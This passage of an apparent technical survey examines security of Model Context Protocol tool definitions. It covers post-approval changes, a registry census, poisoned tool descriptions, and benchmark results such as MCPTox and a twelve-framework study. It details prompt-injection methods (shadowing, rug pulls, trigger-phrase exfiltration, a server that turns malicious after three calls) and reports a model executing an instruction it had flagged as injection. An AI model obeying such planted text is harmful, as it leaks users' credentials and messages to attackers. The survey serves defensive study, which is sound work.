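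A review before deployment has the same flaw over a longer period. If the reviewer checks the converter in March and the assistant uses it in June, the vendor has had three months to change it. Because a company can't combine the review and the use into one operation, it can only review again or have the host compare what the server offers at the time of use with what the reviewer approved.

### What the 1976 result rules out

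Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every access system, whether a right could spread to the wrong party. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or process, a column for each object, and a set of rights in every cell. Commands test whether certain rights are present and then add or remove rights, or create and destroy rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not hold it before. Their proof builds a table that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so that a right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen. The result therefore rules out a universal checker for agent platforms whose rights can change in such general ways. It doesn't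 show that any particular agent is unsafe, or that nobody could prove it safe. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, and *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, mentions another system from the same year for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size. The question can also be answered if no new users or objects can be created, though possibly too slowly to be useful. A more immediate difficulty for the office assistant is that the model assumes a known list of commands, while the vendor can add a tool that no reviewer has seen.

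A search for leaks can still be worthwhile. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) relies on the problem being semi-decidable, which means that a search will eventually find any leak that exists but may run forever if there is none. Similarly, people who scan skills can confirm a flaw by carrying out the attack, but a scan that finds nothing does not prove that there are no flaws.

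*SoK* (2025), a paper on trust and authorisation in agents, proves a version of the theorem for agents: no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions whatever input it receives. This limits predictions of what an agent will attempt, but a host can refuse a forbidden call without predicting anything. Refusing single calls is not always enough, however, because some permitted calls are dangerous in sequence, and *SoK*'s fixed set doesn't identify which. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) points to ChainCaps, a system designed for this problem, which reduces what later calls may do as a chain of calls goes on.

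### What a review is worth

A static review takes little time. The fixed checks in the scanner from Gandhi and colleagues took about 16 minutes for all 1,587 skills, with a median of 0.04 seconds per skill. A language model took another 55 minutes to read the instructions, and validating the results took less than an hour. At that speed, a registry could scan every new version of every skill.

A review before deployment can also catch malicious code and ordinary programming flaws. An audit by the security firm Koi Research, cited by Koc and colleagues, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, some of which stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control. A scan that keeps a user from installing one of these skills protects them from it, even if it misses other problems. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a scan of 1,899 open-source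 MCP servers that found conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of them.

Many flaws are easy to fix once someone has found them. Gandhi and colleagues tested fixes for their 53 confirmed findings and the two combined flaws. In 47 of the 55 cases, the fix stopped the researchers' own attack in all three attempts and the skill still did its job. Six fixes helped partially, and two could not run in the test environment. The researchers did not test whether an attacker who knew about a fix could get around it.

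Some of what a reviewer establishes also remains true after later changes, such as the fact that the credential for the drive is read-only. The same holds for any limit that the company's own systems enforce, as long as nobody changes those systems.

The Slack flaw shows how a review can lead to such a limit. The original skill sent messages through the shell, so a user who had approved shell commands in advance had also approved every Slack message. Gandhi and colleagues looked at eight replacements. One did not work with their agents, and four did not require approval. Two instructed the model to ask for confirmation, which injected text could override. The last, published by Slack itself, sends messages through an MCP tool that has its own approval setting in the host. The user can keep shell commands approved and still have the host ask before sending each message.

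## How remote tool definitions change after approval

Because the office assistant's settings contain only the converter's address, the host has to keep fetching the tool definitions from the vendor's server. Each fetch can bring in definitions that nobody at the company has reviewed.

### Fetching the list and hearing about changes

Under the current specification, a change gets from the vendor's server to the assistant in five steps:

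1. The host sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a long list in pages, and the host requests each further page with a marker from the one before.
2. The server returns the tools currently available to that caller. Along with the name, description, input schema and annotations, a definition can include a display title, icons and a schema for the tool's output.
3. To learn of later changes, the host sends a `subscriptions/listen` request with the option `toolsListChanged`. The server keeps this connection open, and its first message lists the kinds of notification it will send.
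4. When its tools change, the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`.
5. The host requests the whole list again.

The notification doesn't include what changed. To find out whether the vendor fixed a typo or added a tool, the host has to keep the old list and compare it with the new one.

The notification may also never arrive. Model Context Protocol recommends that servers send it but doesn't require them to, and the recommendation applies only if the server has declared the feature and the host has subscribed. An operator who wants to hide a change can choose not to send it. A notification can also be lost when a connection drops. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) allows a host to treat an unexpected drop as a reason to reconnect, but the latest revision removed the mechanism for redelivering missed messages, so a host should fetch the list again after reconnecting.

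Hosts also differ in what they do with a notification. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the client in the official Python software kit can store a tool list and reuse it. The client deletes the stored copy when it receives a notification, and never keeps one for more than 24 hours, whatever the server suggests. In a feature request titled *MCP*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that its command-line version ignores the notification, which delays new tools until a restart but doesn't block them.

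### What the revision of July 2026 altered

Under the Model Context Protocol, hosts and servers used to open a session with a handshake, and a server could offer different tools on different connections. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions and the handshake, according to the protocol's changelog. Each request now carries the protocol version and the host's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server may no longer vary its list of tools by connection or as a side effect of other requests.

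This rule helps reviewers a little, because a reviewer and the assistant should now get the same list of tools if they use the same credentials. But servers may still vary the list by credentials, so someone who reviews the converter with an administrator's key may see different tools from those the assistant gets with the employee's key. The rule also depends on the vendor's honesty, since a host can't see what the server sends to others.

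Without sessions, the protocol no longer has an obvious moment for a security check. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), an engineer who builds agent systems argues that companies now have to inspect every call, not just the start of a session. Kale focuses mostly on stolen credentials, but the same reasoning applies to tool definitions. Checking them only at the start of a session was never enough, because the tool list could already change during one.

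The revision also added two fields to every complete reply to `tools/list`. The field `ttlMs` gives the number of milliseconds for which the host may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` specifies whether a stored copy may serve other users. A host that received a list at time $t_r$ treats it as fresh while

$$t < t_r + \text{ttlMs}$$

McCaffrey (2026) proposed the fields in *TTL for List Results* because many hosts and servers had trouble keeping connections open for notifications. Hosts also could not tell a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second.

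A tool list's `ttlMs` value indicates how long the host can treat the list as fresh, but not whether its definitions are still the ones someone approved. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* calls the field a "freshness hint" and allows servers to change their tools before the time is up. Suppose the vendor sends a list with a `ttlMs` of 300,000 (five minutes) and rewrites a description one minute later. Unless a notification arrives, the host may use the old description for four more minutes. It then fetches the new one and treats that as fresh for another five. Nothing in this exchange compares either version with the one the company reviewed.

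McCaffrey considered that a malicious server could set a very long cache time and leave hosts with an outdated list, but judged the risk minimal because hosts can ignore the hint. For approval, a long cache time may even be safer, because the host keeps using definitions that someone has had a chance to review, although the code behind them can still change. A short cache time lets in unreviewed text sooner.

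### What hosts have to do when a definition changes

The specification doesn't require a host to ask anyone before using a changed definition, tell the user about the change, or keep the old version. It does require hosts to distrust a tool's annotations unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that hosts make clear which tools the model has, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and show the user a tool's inputs before calling it.

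The protocol's general principles are stricter. Hosts must get explicit consent before calling any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. Model Context Protocol states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. Even a host that asks before every call may show only the call, so the user could approve it without knowing that the tool's description has changed.

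Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers attacks on login procedures, stolen tokens and malicious local servers in detail, but has no section on changed tool definitions. A proposal to make servers publish a fingerprint of every tool was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026), and the July list of changes doesn't include it.

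Changing a tool's annotations can also affect approval prompts. The annotation `readOnlyHint` declares that a tool doesn't modify anything, and a host may run such a tool without asking. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations and recommends skipping a prompt only if the server is trusted. Most hosts, though, trust any server that has been installed. On such a host, an operator could set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files, and the prompt might disappear. The operator would then have decided how the company's approval rule applied without changing its wording.

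### The converter in March and in June

Suppose the company reviewed the converter in March and the vendor has since added cover pages:

| Part of the definition | Reviewed in March | Served in June |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `convert_document` | `convert_document` |
| Description | Converts a document to PDF. | Converts a document to PDF with a cover page. For a better cover page, include the recipients and the accompanying message. |
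| Required input | The file | The file |
| Optional input | None | Recipients, message |

The employee again asks the model to make a PDF of the supplier's contract and mail it to Dana. In March, the model would have sent the vendor only the contract. In June, it may well also send Dana's name and the text of the mail, because the tool's description recommends including them and the input schema has fields for them. If the employee is forwarding an earlier conversation, the vendor may get that too.

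The flow from mail to the converter was already one of the assistant's nine flows in March, because the converter accepted any text the model passed to it. But sending mail that way would have taken an attack or a mistake, and now it can happen in ordinary use. Comparing only the tools' names would not reveal the change, and neither would rereading the settings.

The vendor in this example wants better cover pages, but a hostile operator could use the same field to give the model instructions unrelated to converting documents.

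### Why operators change their tools

Most remote services change because their operators are still working on them. EDITED is unusually open about this in *Versioning & breaking changes*. It runs one version of its MCP server for everybody and keeps adding tools and parameters, and sometimes a change breaks existing uses. It publishes a dated changelog and a fingerprint that callers can read from the connection. Its two conventional APIs have a version number in their addresses, so callers can tell which version they are using.

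Operators also fix misleading descriptions and withdraw tools that don't work. Sometimes the list changes without any change to the code. For example, an employee is promoted and the server then offers their account more tools. The Python kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, treats these changes as normal and notes that tools appear while a server is running.

Hostile changes use the same mechanism. An operator can offer a harmless tool, wait until enough people have approved it, and then change it, which security researchers call a rug pull. An honest operator can sell the service to someone else or lose control of the account that publishes it. *Why MCP security is different* points out that a malicious remote operator can switch descriptions on a timer, and that few users of local servers inspect the updates they install.

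A malicious update looks the same to the host as a legitimate one, because both arrive as a new list of tool definitions from the same address, over an encrypted connection, with valid credentials. A host that blocked every change would mostly block legitimate ones.

### What the registry census counted

The official MCP registry is a public directory in which anyone can publish a server. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all of it as it stood in August 2026: 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Of these servers, 8,900 had published more than one version, and Kraishan compared each version with the next. These are the results for the 8,900:

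| What changed between versions | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Description, packages or remote addresses | 51.1% |
| Something changed silently | 40.6% |
| The server's description | 36.4% |
| The remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows. "Host" in the last row means a computer's name on the internet, not the program that runs an agent. Kraishan calls a change silent if the meaning or destination changes while all identifiers stay the same.

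Under this definition, any rewritten description is a silent change, even if only a typo was corrected, and most silent changes are rewritten descriptions. The 40.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many servers changed in a way that matters for security.

The 4.2 per cent represents 370 servers that kept their registry name while their address moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The share among remote servers must be higher, because the 8,900 include many servers that have no remote address. A new registry entry would not redirect the office assistant, because its settings contain the converter's address, but it would redirect a host that looks servers up by name.

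Among servers that changed at all, the median time from first publication to first change was less than a day, and three quarters first changed within a week. Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed, because these times are measured from publication, not installation. Publishers seem to correct many new entries soon after submitting them. A company that installed such a server two months after publication would have reviewed the corrected entry.

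The census also can't show whether tool definitions changed. None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. Kraishan compared descriptions of whole servers, written for people browsing the directory. The converter's vendor could make the March-to-June change without publishing a new version in the registry, and the census would count the server as unchanged.

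### Reading the odds ratio

Kraishan also looked for security weaknesses by running a pattern-matching scanner over the source code of 14,353 servers. Of these, 6,699 had several versions, which made it possible to compare weaknesses with changes. The result was an odds ratio of 2.96, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.56 to 3.42:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

Here $a$ is the number of silently changed servers with at least one high-severity finding and $b$ the number without, while $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for the other servers. If 10 per cent of the other servers had such a finding, an odds ratio of 2.96 would mean that about 25 per cent of the silently changed ones did, so the share would be about 2.5 times as high, not three times.

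This is an association, and Kraishan doesn't claim that changes cause weaknesses. The paper's simplest explanation is that careless development leads to both. Server size may also contribute, since servers with more code had more findings and may also change more often. The 2.96 figure is not adjusted for size.

Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and confirmed 56 per cent. Most high-severity findings concerned servers that were open to the network without a login, which is a weakness but not a sign of malice. The scanner found no openly hostile instructions in the 69,027 tool declarations it recovered from source code, though it would miss disguised ones. Frequent silent changes are therefore a reason to look at a server more closely, and Kraishan recommends using them as a warning sign because anyone can easily check for them without access to the code.

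### How often the tools themselves change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the tools that the registry leaves out. The study collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers and compared the tools in each server's first and latest versions. Developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1 per cent, so fewer than half remained unchanged. The most common changes were rewritten descriptions and added tools.

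These servers came from a package manager, so a user could in principle have stayed on an old version. To study remote servers, Liu and colleagues tracked 1,869 projects on Smithery, a commercial platform that lists and hosts MCP servers. The most common kinds of change were the same as for the packaged servers, but operators of remote servers tended to adjust the inputs of existing tools. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent in twelve weeks.

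The researchers then tested whether such changes affect an agent's work. They took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and generated 201 tasks for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then rewrote the servers' code in up to five rounds, imitating the kinds of change that developers make while keeping the original functions. A separate model scored how well agents completed each task, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
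|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

Adding tools and rewriting descriptions did the most damage, while removing tools made little difference. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally searched by city and got a perfect score. The rewritten description of one input mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes, searched only one station in each city and missed the other trains, which reduced its score to 5. Nobody had tried to mislead the agent, and it could still have searched by city.

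This decline probably overstates the harm that updates do, because Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that could be solved with them. They also ran 86 tasks on 50 past versions of real servers, and the three models scored between 4.1 and 12.3 per cent lower on those than on the current versions. This suggests that agents have trouble with any version other than the one a task was written for. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a few reworded sentences can change which calls an agent makes.

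A company that tested the office assistant in March can't assume that the results still apply in June. The vendor's update may have made the assistant worse at its job or led it to send the vendor more data than before.

### Who runs the remote servers

In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 remote servers, 150 listed on Smithery and 29 in the official registry. Sohail reached only 76. Of these, 56 ran on Smithery's own platform, and 65 had addresses on Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites.

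The Smithery figure mostly reflects the choice of sample. All 56 reachable servers from Smithery's list ran on Smithery's platform, but none of the 20 from the official registry did. The sample is also small, and its date is doubtful because Sohail dates it to June 2025, three months before the oldest record that Kraishan found in the official registry. The Cloudflare figure shows whose network answers a request, but not who writes the tool definitions.

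If the converter runs on a shared platform, the office assistant may depend on that platform's security as well as the vendor's. An attacker who breaks into the platform could change the converter's definitions along with those of many other servers.

Of the 76 reachable servers, 63 required a login before they would list their tools. The logins that keep strangers from using a server also keep outside researchers from scanning its tool definitions. Sohail could examine the tools of only seven servers, all of which passed an automated scan for hidden instructions. A company therefore can't count on a public scan of the converter and has to request its tool list with the assistant's own credentials.

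## Poisoned tool descriptions

Tool-description poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition. A hostile operator of the converter could use it to influence both the converter and other people's tools.

### Influence before any call

Suppose the converter's vendor has a support channel in the company's team chat, and the employee is a member. An attacker on the vendor's staff adds a sentence to the converter's description. It claims that, for technical reasons, the assistant must post a summary of any mail it reads in the support channel. The employee then asks what came in overnight:

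1. The host puts the tool definitions from all four connections in the model's input, followed by the employee's question.
2. The model writes a call to the mail tool. The host runs it and adds the new mail to the input.
3. If the model obeys the converter's description, it also writes a call to the chat tool, with a summary of the mail.
4. The host has no rule against chat posts, so it posts the summary where the attacker can read it.

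The agent never called the converter, so a log of the session would list one mail call and one chat call, both to the company's own tools. An approval prompt on the converter would not have helped, because it would never have appeared.

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* calls attacks through tool descriptions "line jumping" because they take effect before the checks on tool calls begin. In its example, a tool description describes a fictional operating system on which every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix actually opens the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other hosts the firm tested followed the instruction when using other tools. MCP keeps servers from communicating with each other, but the attack still works across servers because the model applies one server's text to another server's tools.

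Some models also give tool descriptions a high rank. OpenAI's message format for its open models puts function tools in the developer message, next to the deployer's own instructions. If instructions conflict, the model should rank the developer message above the user's words and put tool results last. On such a model, the vendor's description would outrank the employee's request, while the same sentence in a converted document would rank last because the document is a tool result. Ye and colleagues found that models don't reliably follow these ranks, but the intended ranking itself favours an attacker who controls a tool description.

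A model can't simply ignore instructions in tool descriptions, because legitimate descriptions contain many of them. Anthropic advises developers to write "extremely detailed" descriptions of at least three or four sentences, covering when the model should use the tool and when it shouldn't. Ahmed and Abbas (2026) observe in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* that a programmer reads a description as documentation, but a language model may also read it as an instruction.

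### The demonstrations of April 2025

The name "tool poisoning attack" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents. In one of its two experiments with the coding tool Cursor, a tool that added two numbers also had a spare text input. The tool's description instructed the model to fill this input with the contents of two files, one with credentials for other servers and one with a private key. Cursor's agent read the files and sent their contents to the tool's server. The user had to confirm the call, but the dialog didn't show the full input.

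In the other experiment, the researchers connected an agent to a trusted mail tool and a malicious adding tool from a different server. The adding tool's description claimed that all mail had to go through a particular address. The agent then sent every mail to that address, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs uses the term "shadowing" for cases where one server's tool description changes how the agent uses another server's tool.

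A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a post-approval change. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. The user approved a harmless tool description. The second time the researchers' server started, it sent a different description, with instructions to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach earlier chats. In Cursor, the attack sent out the user's chat history through WhatsApp itself. The agent never had to call the fact tool, so running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have prevented the leak.

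Willison connected these findings to the confused deputy that same month.

An attacker can also write a poisoned description that takes effect only after a trigger. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation so far when the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The trigger could also be something that looks like a password or a project name, so that the attacker receives only valuable conversations. A reviewer who tested such a tool for an hour might never trigger it.

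### Input fields, results and borrowed names

A tool definition has several places for text, and an attacker can use most of them:

| Variant | Where the attacker's text is | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | The tool's main description | The converter's description gives a rule for chat posts |
| Poisoned input field | The explanation of one input | The explanation of the "message" input requests the whole mailbox |
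| Poisoned result | The text a tool returns after a call | A converted contract comes back with an added instruction |
| Imitation | The tool's name and purpose | The vendor adds its own tool called `send_mail` |
| Later update | Any of these places, after approval | The June definition contains text that the March one did not |

Kosman (2025) argues in *Poison everywhere* that research had focused too much on the main description, since the attack works across the entire schema. In the cover-page example, the vendor could leave the converter's description unchanged and write the instruction into the explanation of an optional input, where someone who compared only the main descriptions would miss it.

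A poisoned tool result reaches the agent only if it calls the tool, but the attacker doesn't need to run a server. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs sent the victim a message containing an instruction. The agent read it while listing recent chats and leaked the victim's contacts. The researchers had to word the message to look like part of the tool's normal output, and found this attack slightly harder than poisoning a description. They suggest this is because models treat tool results as less privileged and because results are less prominent in the input.

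Imitation works only if the model or the host confuses two tools. If the host combines two tool lists that both contain `send_mail`, it may keep only one, and the model may then send the employee's mail to the vendor's server. Shadowing leaves the trusted tool in place and changes how the model uses it. A host can prevent exact duplicates by rejecting repeated names, but this doesn't stop shadowing or a tool with a slightly different name.

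### An attack that waited for the third call

The converter's vendor could also send a poisoned definition only to customers who have already started using the converter. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the company Pillar Security, found a remote server that worked this way in August 2026 and describes it in *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026). The server, called productivity-suite, offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. It counted each client's tool calls and, after three, replaced its ordinary definitions with instructions to find private keys, cloud credentials and command histories, and to hide this from the user.

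The malicious text was in the server's code from the start, so its operator didn't have to change anything on the day of the attack. A reviewer who connected to the server, read the tool definitions and tried each tool once would have made two calls and seen nothing wrong. The protocol's July revision forbids a server from changing its tool list as a side effect of other requests, but this server did.

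One GitHub account had submitted the server to unrelated software projects in 23 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the server's address to a project's MCP settings. When Fogel checked, no project had merged any of the 23, and Fogel doesn't report any victims. The case therefore shows that somebody has tried the attack outside a laboratory, but not that it has done damage.

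Nobody has a good estimate of how common poisoned definitions are. Kraishan's scanner found no openly hostile instructions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan of 1,899 open-source servers that reported tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of them. The two scanners probably count different things. Both read source code, so they don't cover remote servers whose operators keep their code private.

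### What MCPTox measured

The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but each involved only a few agents. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test. They used language models to help write 1,348 attacks for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. For each attack, they put a poisoned tool definition in the model's input next to the real ones, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which tool calls it wrote. They tested 20 model settings, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without reasoning (text the model writes to work through a problem before answering).

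The attack success rate averaged 36.5 per cent and was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 per cent. Attacks that changed an input of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked most often, at 46.7 per cent. The researchers think these changes are harder to notice because the user wanted the call itself. Attacks that made the model call a different tool succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time when the user asked for what the poisoned tool appeared to do, and 26.7 per cent of the time when the user asked for something else.

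Models almost never refused the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3 per cent. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored it without refusing.

Wang and colleagues also took attacks that an older benchmark had written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for attacks written as descriptions. The older attacks only named an action. A description is always in the input, so an attack there also has to specify when the model should act, and a plausible reason helps. The team adds that tool results have the advantage of being the newest text in the input, whereas Invariant Labs had suggested that they are less prominent than descriptions. Neither group tested its explanation, so their results mainly show that an attack has to suit the place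 where it appears. A model's score against poisoned mail is therefore a poor guide to how it handles poisoned descriptions.

The paper's claim that more capable models are often more vulnerable has mixed support. Reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent for the 8B model. But the larger 14B model had lower rates than the 8B model both with and without reasoning. Some weak models may also have had low rates only because they could not carry out an attack with several steps.

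Adding an attention-grabbing tag like the one in the first demonstrations raised the mean success rate by only 2.0 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, it cut the success rate of changed inputs from 47.7 to 6.4 per cent. This fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise familiar attacks rather than where text comes from.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

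Programmers usually build an agent with a framework, a library that fetches tool definitions, passes them to the model and runs the tool calls the model makes. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested whether frameworks protect against poisoning. The 9,720 test runs, carried out in July 2026, covered every combination of 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, which has no framework layer and was included for comparison.

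In each run, the researchers connected an agent to an honest server with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned tool definitions. A shared folder contained a fake secret. They gave the agent an ordinary task and watched a web server that stood in for the attacker's. They counted an attack as successful if a request reached that server, or if the agent made a tool call that matched the attack, for example by containing the attacker's address or reading the planted file.

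The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9 per cent. The evidence for these successes varies a lot in strength:

| Evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached it, but without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a matching tool call, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

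Most runs in the last row could not have produced a request. In 1,067 of them, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but sent nothing onwards. A real attacker would have received the contents of the call, which may not have included a secret. In another 290, the agent read the planted file. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't run the same tasks with clean definitions, so some agents might have opened that file anyway. The 22.9 per cent is best read as the share of runs in which the agent did something the attacker wanted, and the 2.8 per cent as the share in which data demonstrably got out.

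The differences between models were much larger than those between most frameworks:

| Model | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

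Refusals had become far more common since MCPTox. Claude Opus 4.8 refused explicitly in 223 runs and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it carried out the instruction after identifying the text as prompt injection. Such warnings in a model's replies are therefore not reliable evidence for a monitor that the model ignored the instruction.

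Newer models were not always safer. The latest Claude models did much better than the generation before, but attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. A low attack success rate may not always mean resistance, because without a clean run for comparison, a model that rarely managed to use its tools would also look safe. The scenarios came from published attacks, so some models may have seen similar ones in training.

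### What the frameworks contributed

Nine of the twelve, including OpenAI's plain interface, had average success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. With no framework, the rate was 25.3 per cent. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code and found that none of the twelve checked tool descriptions on purpose. Each passed them to the model unchanged, and none compared a new list with an old one.

For a typical model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates across these nine frameworks was about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5. The choice of framework can matter for a particular model, even though no framework in this group is safer on average.

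The other three had unusual rates, none of which came from inspecting descriptions:

- AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 per cent. The component that runs its tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request, although the model still wrote the malicious call.
- Pydantic AI had 16.6 per cent because it rejects duplicate tool names. Fourteen of the 45 scenarios reused a trusted tool's name, so 250 runs ended before the model saw anything. In the remaining runs the rate was 25.0 per cent, the same as elsewhere.
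- smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4 per cent. It presents tools to the model as program code, and Shaikh and Montaruli think this bypasses training based on the usual format.

Pydantic AI's advantage may partly reflect how the researchers set up the test. In five other frameworks, duplicate names would have caused a failure or dropped one definition. The researchers merged the lists themselves there and kept the malicious version. A program built differently on one of these frameworks might have blocked some of the attacks by accident.

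### Which attacks worked, and which the study only simulated

Attacks through a tool's inputs had the highest success rate, 51.9 per cent. The largest group of scenarios, most of which poisoned the tool's description, succeeded in 27.2 per cent of runs. Attacks that used invisible characters never succeeded. Payloads in Chinese or German that posed as compliance rules had a success rate of 66.0 per cent, so a review that covers only English text would miss some of the most effective payloads.

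Some categories have misleading names. The study reports 10.0 per cent for injection through notifications and 3.8 per cent for tools registered while the agent is running, but in these scenarios the malicious server sent no notification and registered no new tool. It supplied an ordinary tool description with a claim that such a channel was involved. The same applies to the scenarios for streamed results and for one form of shadowing. These rates measure how models react to the claims, not how safe the channels are.

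The study also gives no usable figure for post-approval changes, or rug pulls. Shaikh and Montaruli list rug pulls among the attacks they implemented, but they don't explain how they staged the change or report a separate rate for it. Every framework fetched the tool list at most once per session, and every run consisted of a single user request. A definition that changed during a run would not have reached the model, so the definition in this scenario was probably poisoned from the start.

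A model that keeps no memory between sessions can't tell a definition poisoned by an update from one poisoned from the start, so the study's rates for descriptions poisoned from the start are a reasonable guide to what happens once a changed definition reaches the model. The rates don't measure how often a host would catch the change before then.

Long conversations are another gap in the research. *SEAL* (2026), a paper on attacks that persist over several rounds, criticises most research on tool poisoning for testing only one round, unlike real use. An employee who uses the office assistant all day gives a poisoned instruction many chances to take effect, so the effect of repeated attempts should be measured separately.

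### A scanner for descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether a simple program could detect poisoned descriptions before they reached the model. Their scanner flags encoded text, phrases that look like instructions, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions from ten public servers, a false alarm rate of 7.2 per cent. At that rate, a company with 500 legitimate tools would get about 36 false alarms.

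The check for instructions made all the detections. The check for encoded text missed the scenarios with encoded payloads because they used a simpler cipher than it was designed to detect. The length check caught nothing extra, and it conflicts with Anthropic's advice to write detailed descriptions. Six of the nine false alarms came from legitimate descriptions that named another tool, for instance to recommend a newer one. Shadowing attacks also name other tools, so stricter rules would flag more legitimate tools.

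Some of the 25 scenarios the scanner missed had the poison outside the tool description. Others had it worded as a policy, written in another language or hidden in invisible characters. An attacker who can test against the scanner would presumably evade it more often than these ready-made scenarios did. The scanner takes few resources to run and stops crude attacks, but a clean result is weak evidence that a tool definition is safe if its author wanted to evade the scanner.

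### Why the rates of the two studies are not comparable

The drop from 36.5 per cent in 2025 to 22.9 per cent in 2026 does not show that the problem shrank, because the studies tested mostly different models with different attacks and defined success differently. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model calls a legitimate tool. They count a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure, because it is easier to notice, and such calls made up 18.9 per cent of their failures. In the later study, calls to the malicious server's own tools count as successes and account for 1,067 of the 2,113 successes.

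DeepSeek-R1's results show how much such choices may matter. The model had one of the highest rates in MCPTox, 70.9 per cent, and one of the lowest in the later study, 3.6 per cent. Updates to the model, the choice of attacks and the counting rules could all have contributed to the difference, and the published figures don't separate their effects. The same problem affects the comparison Shaikh and Montaruli suggest between their highest rate for a single model, 49.7 per cent, and the 72.8 per cent from MCPTox.

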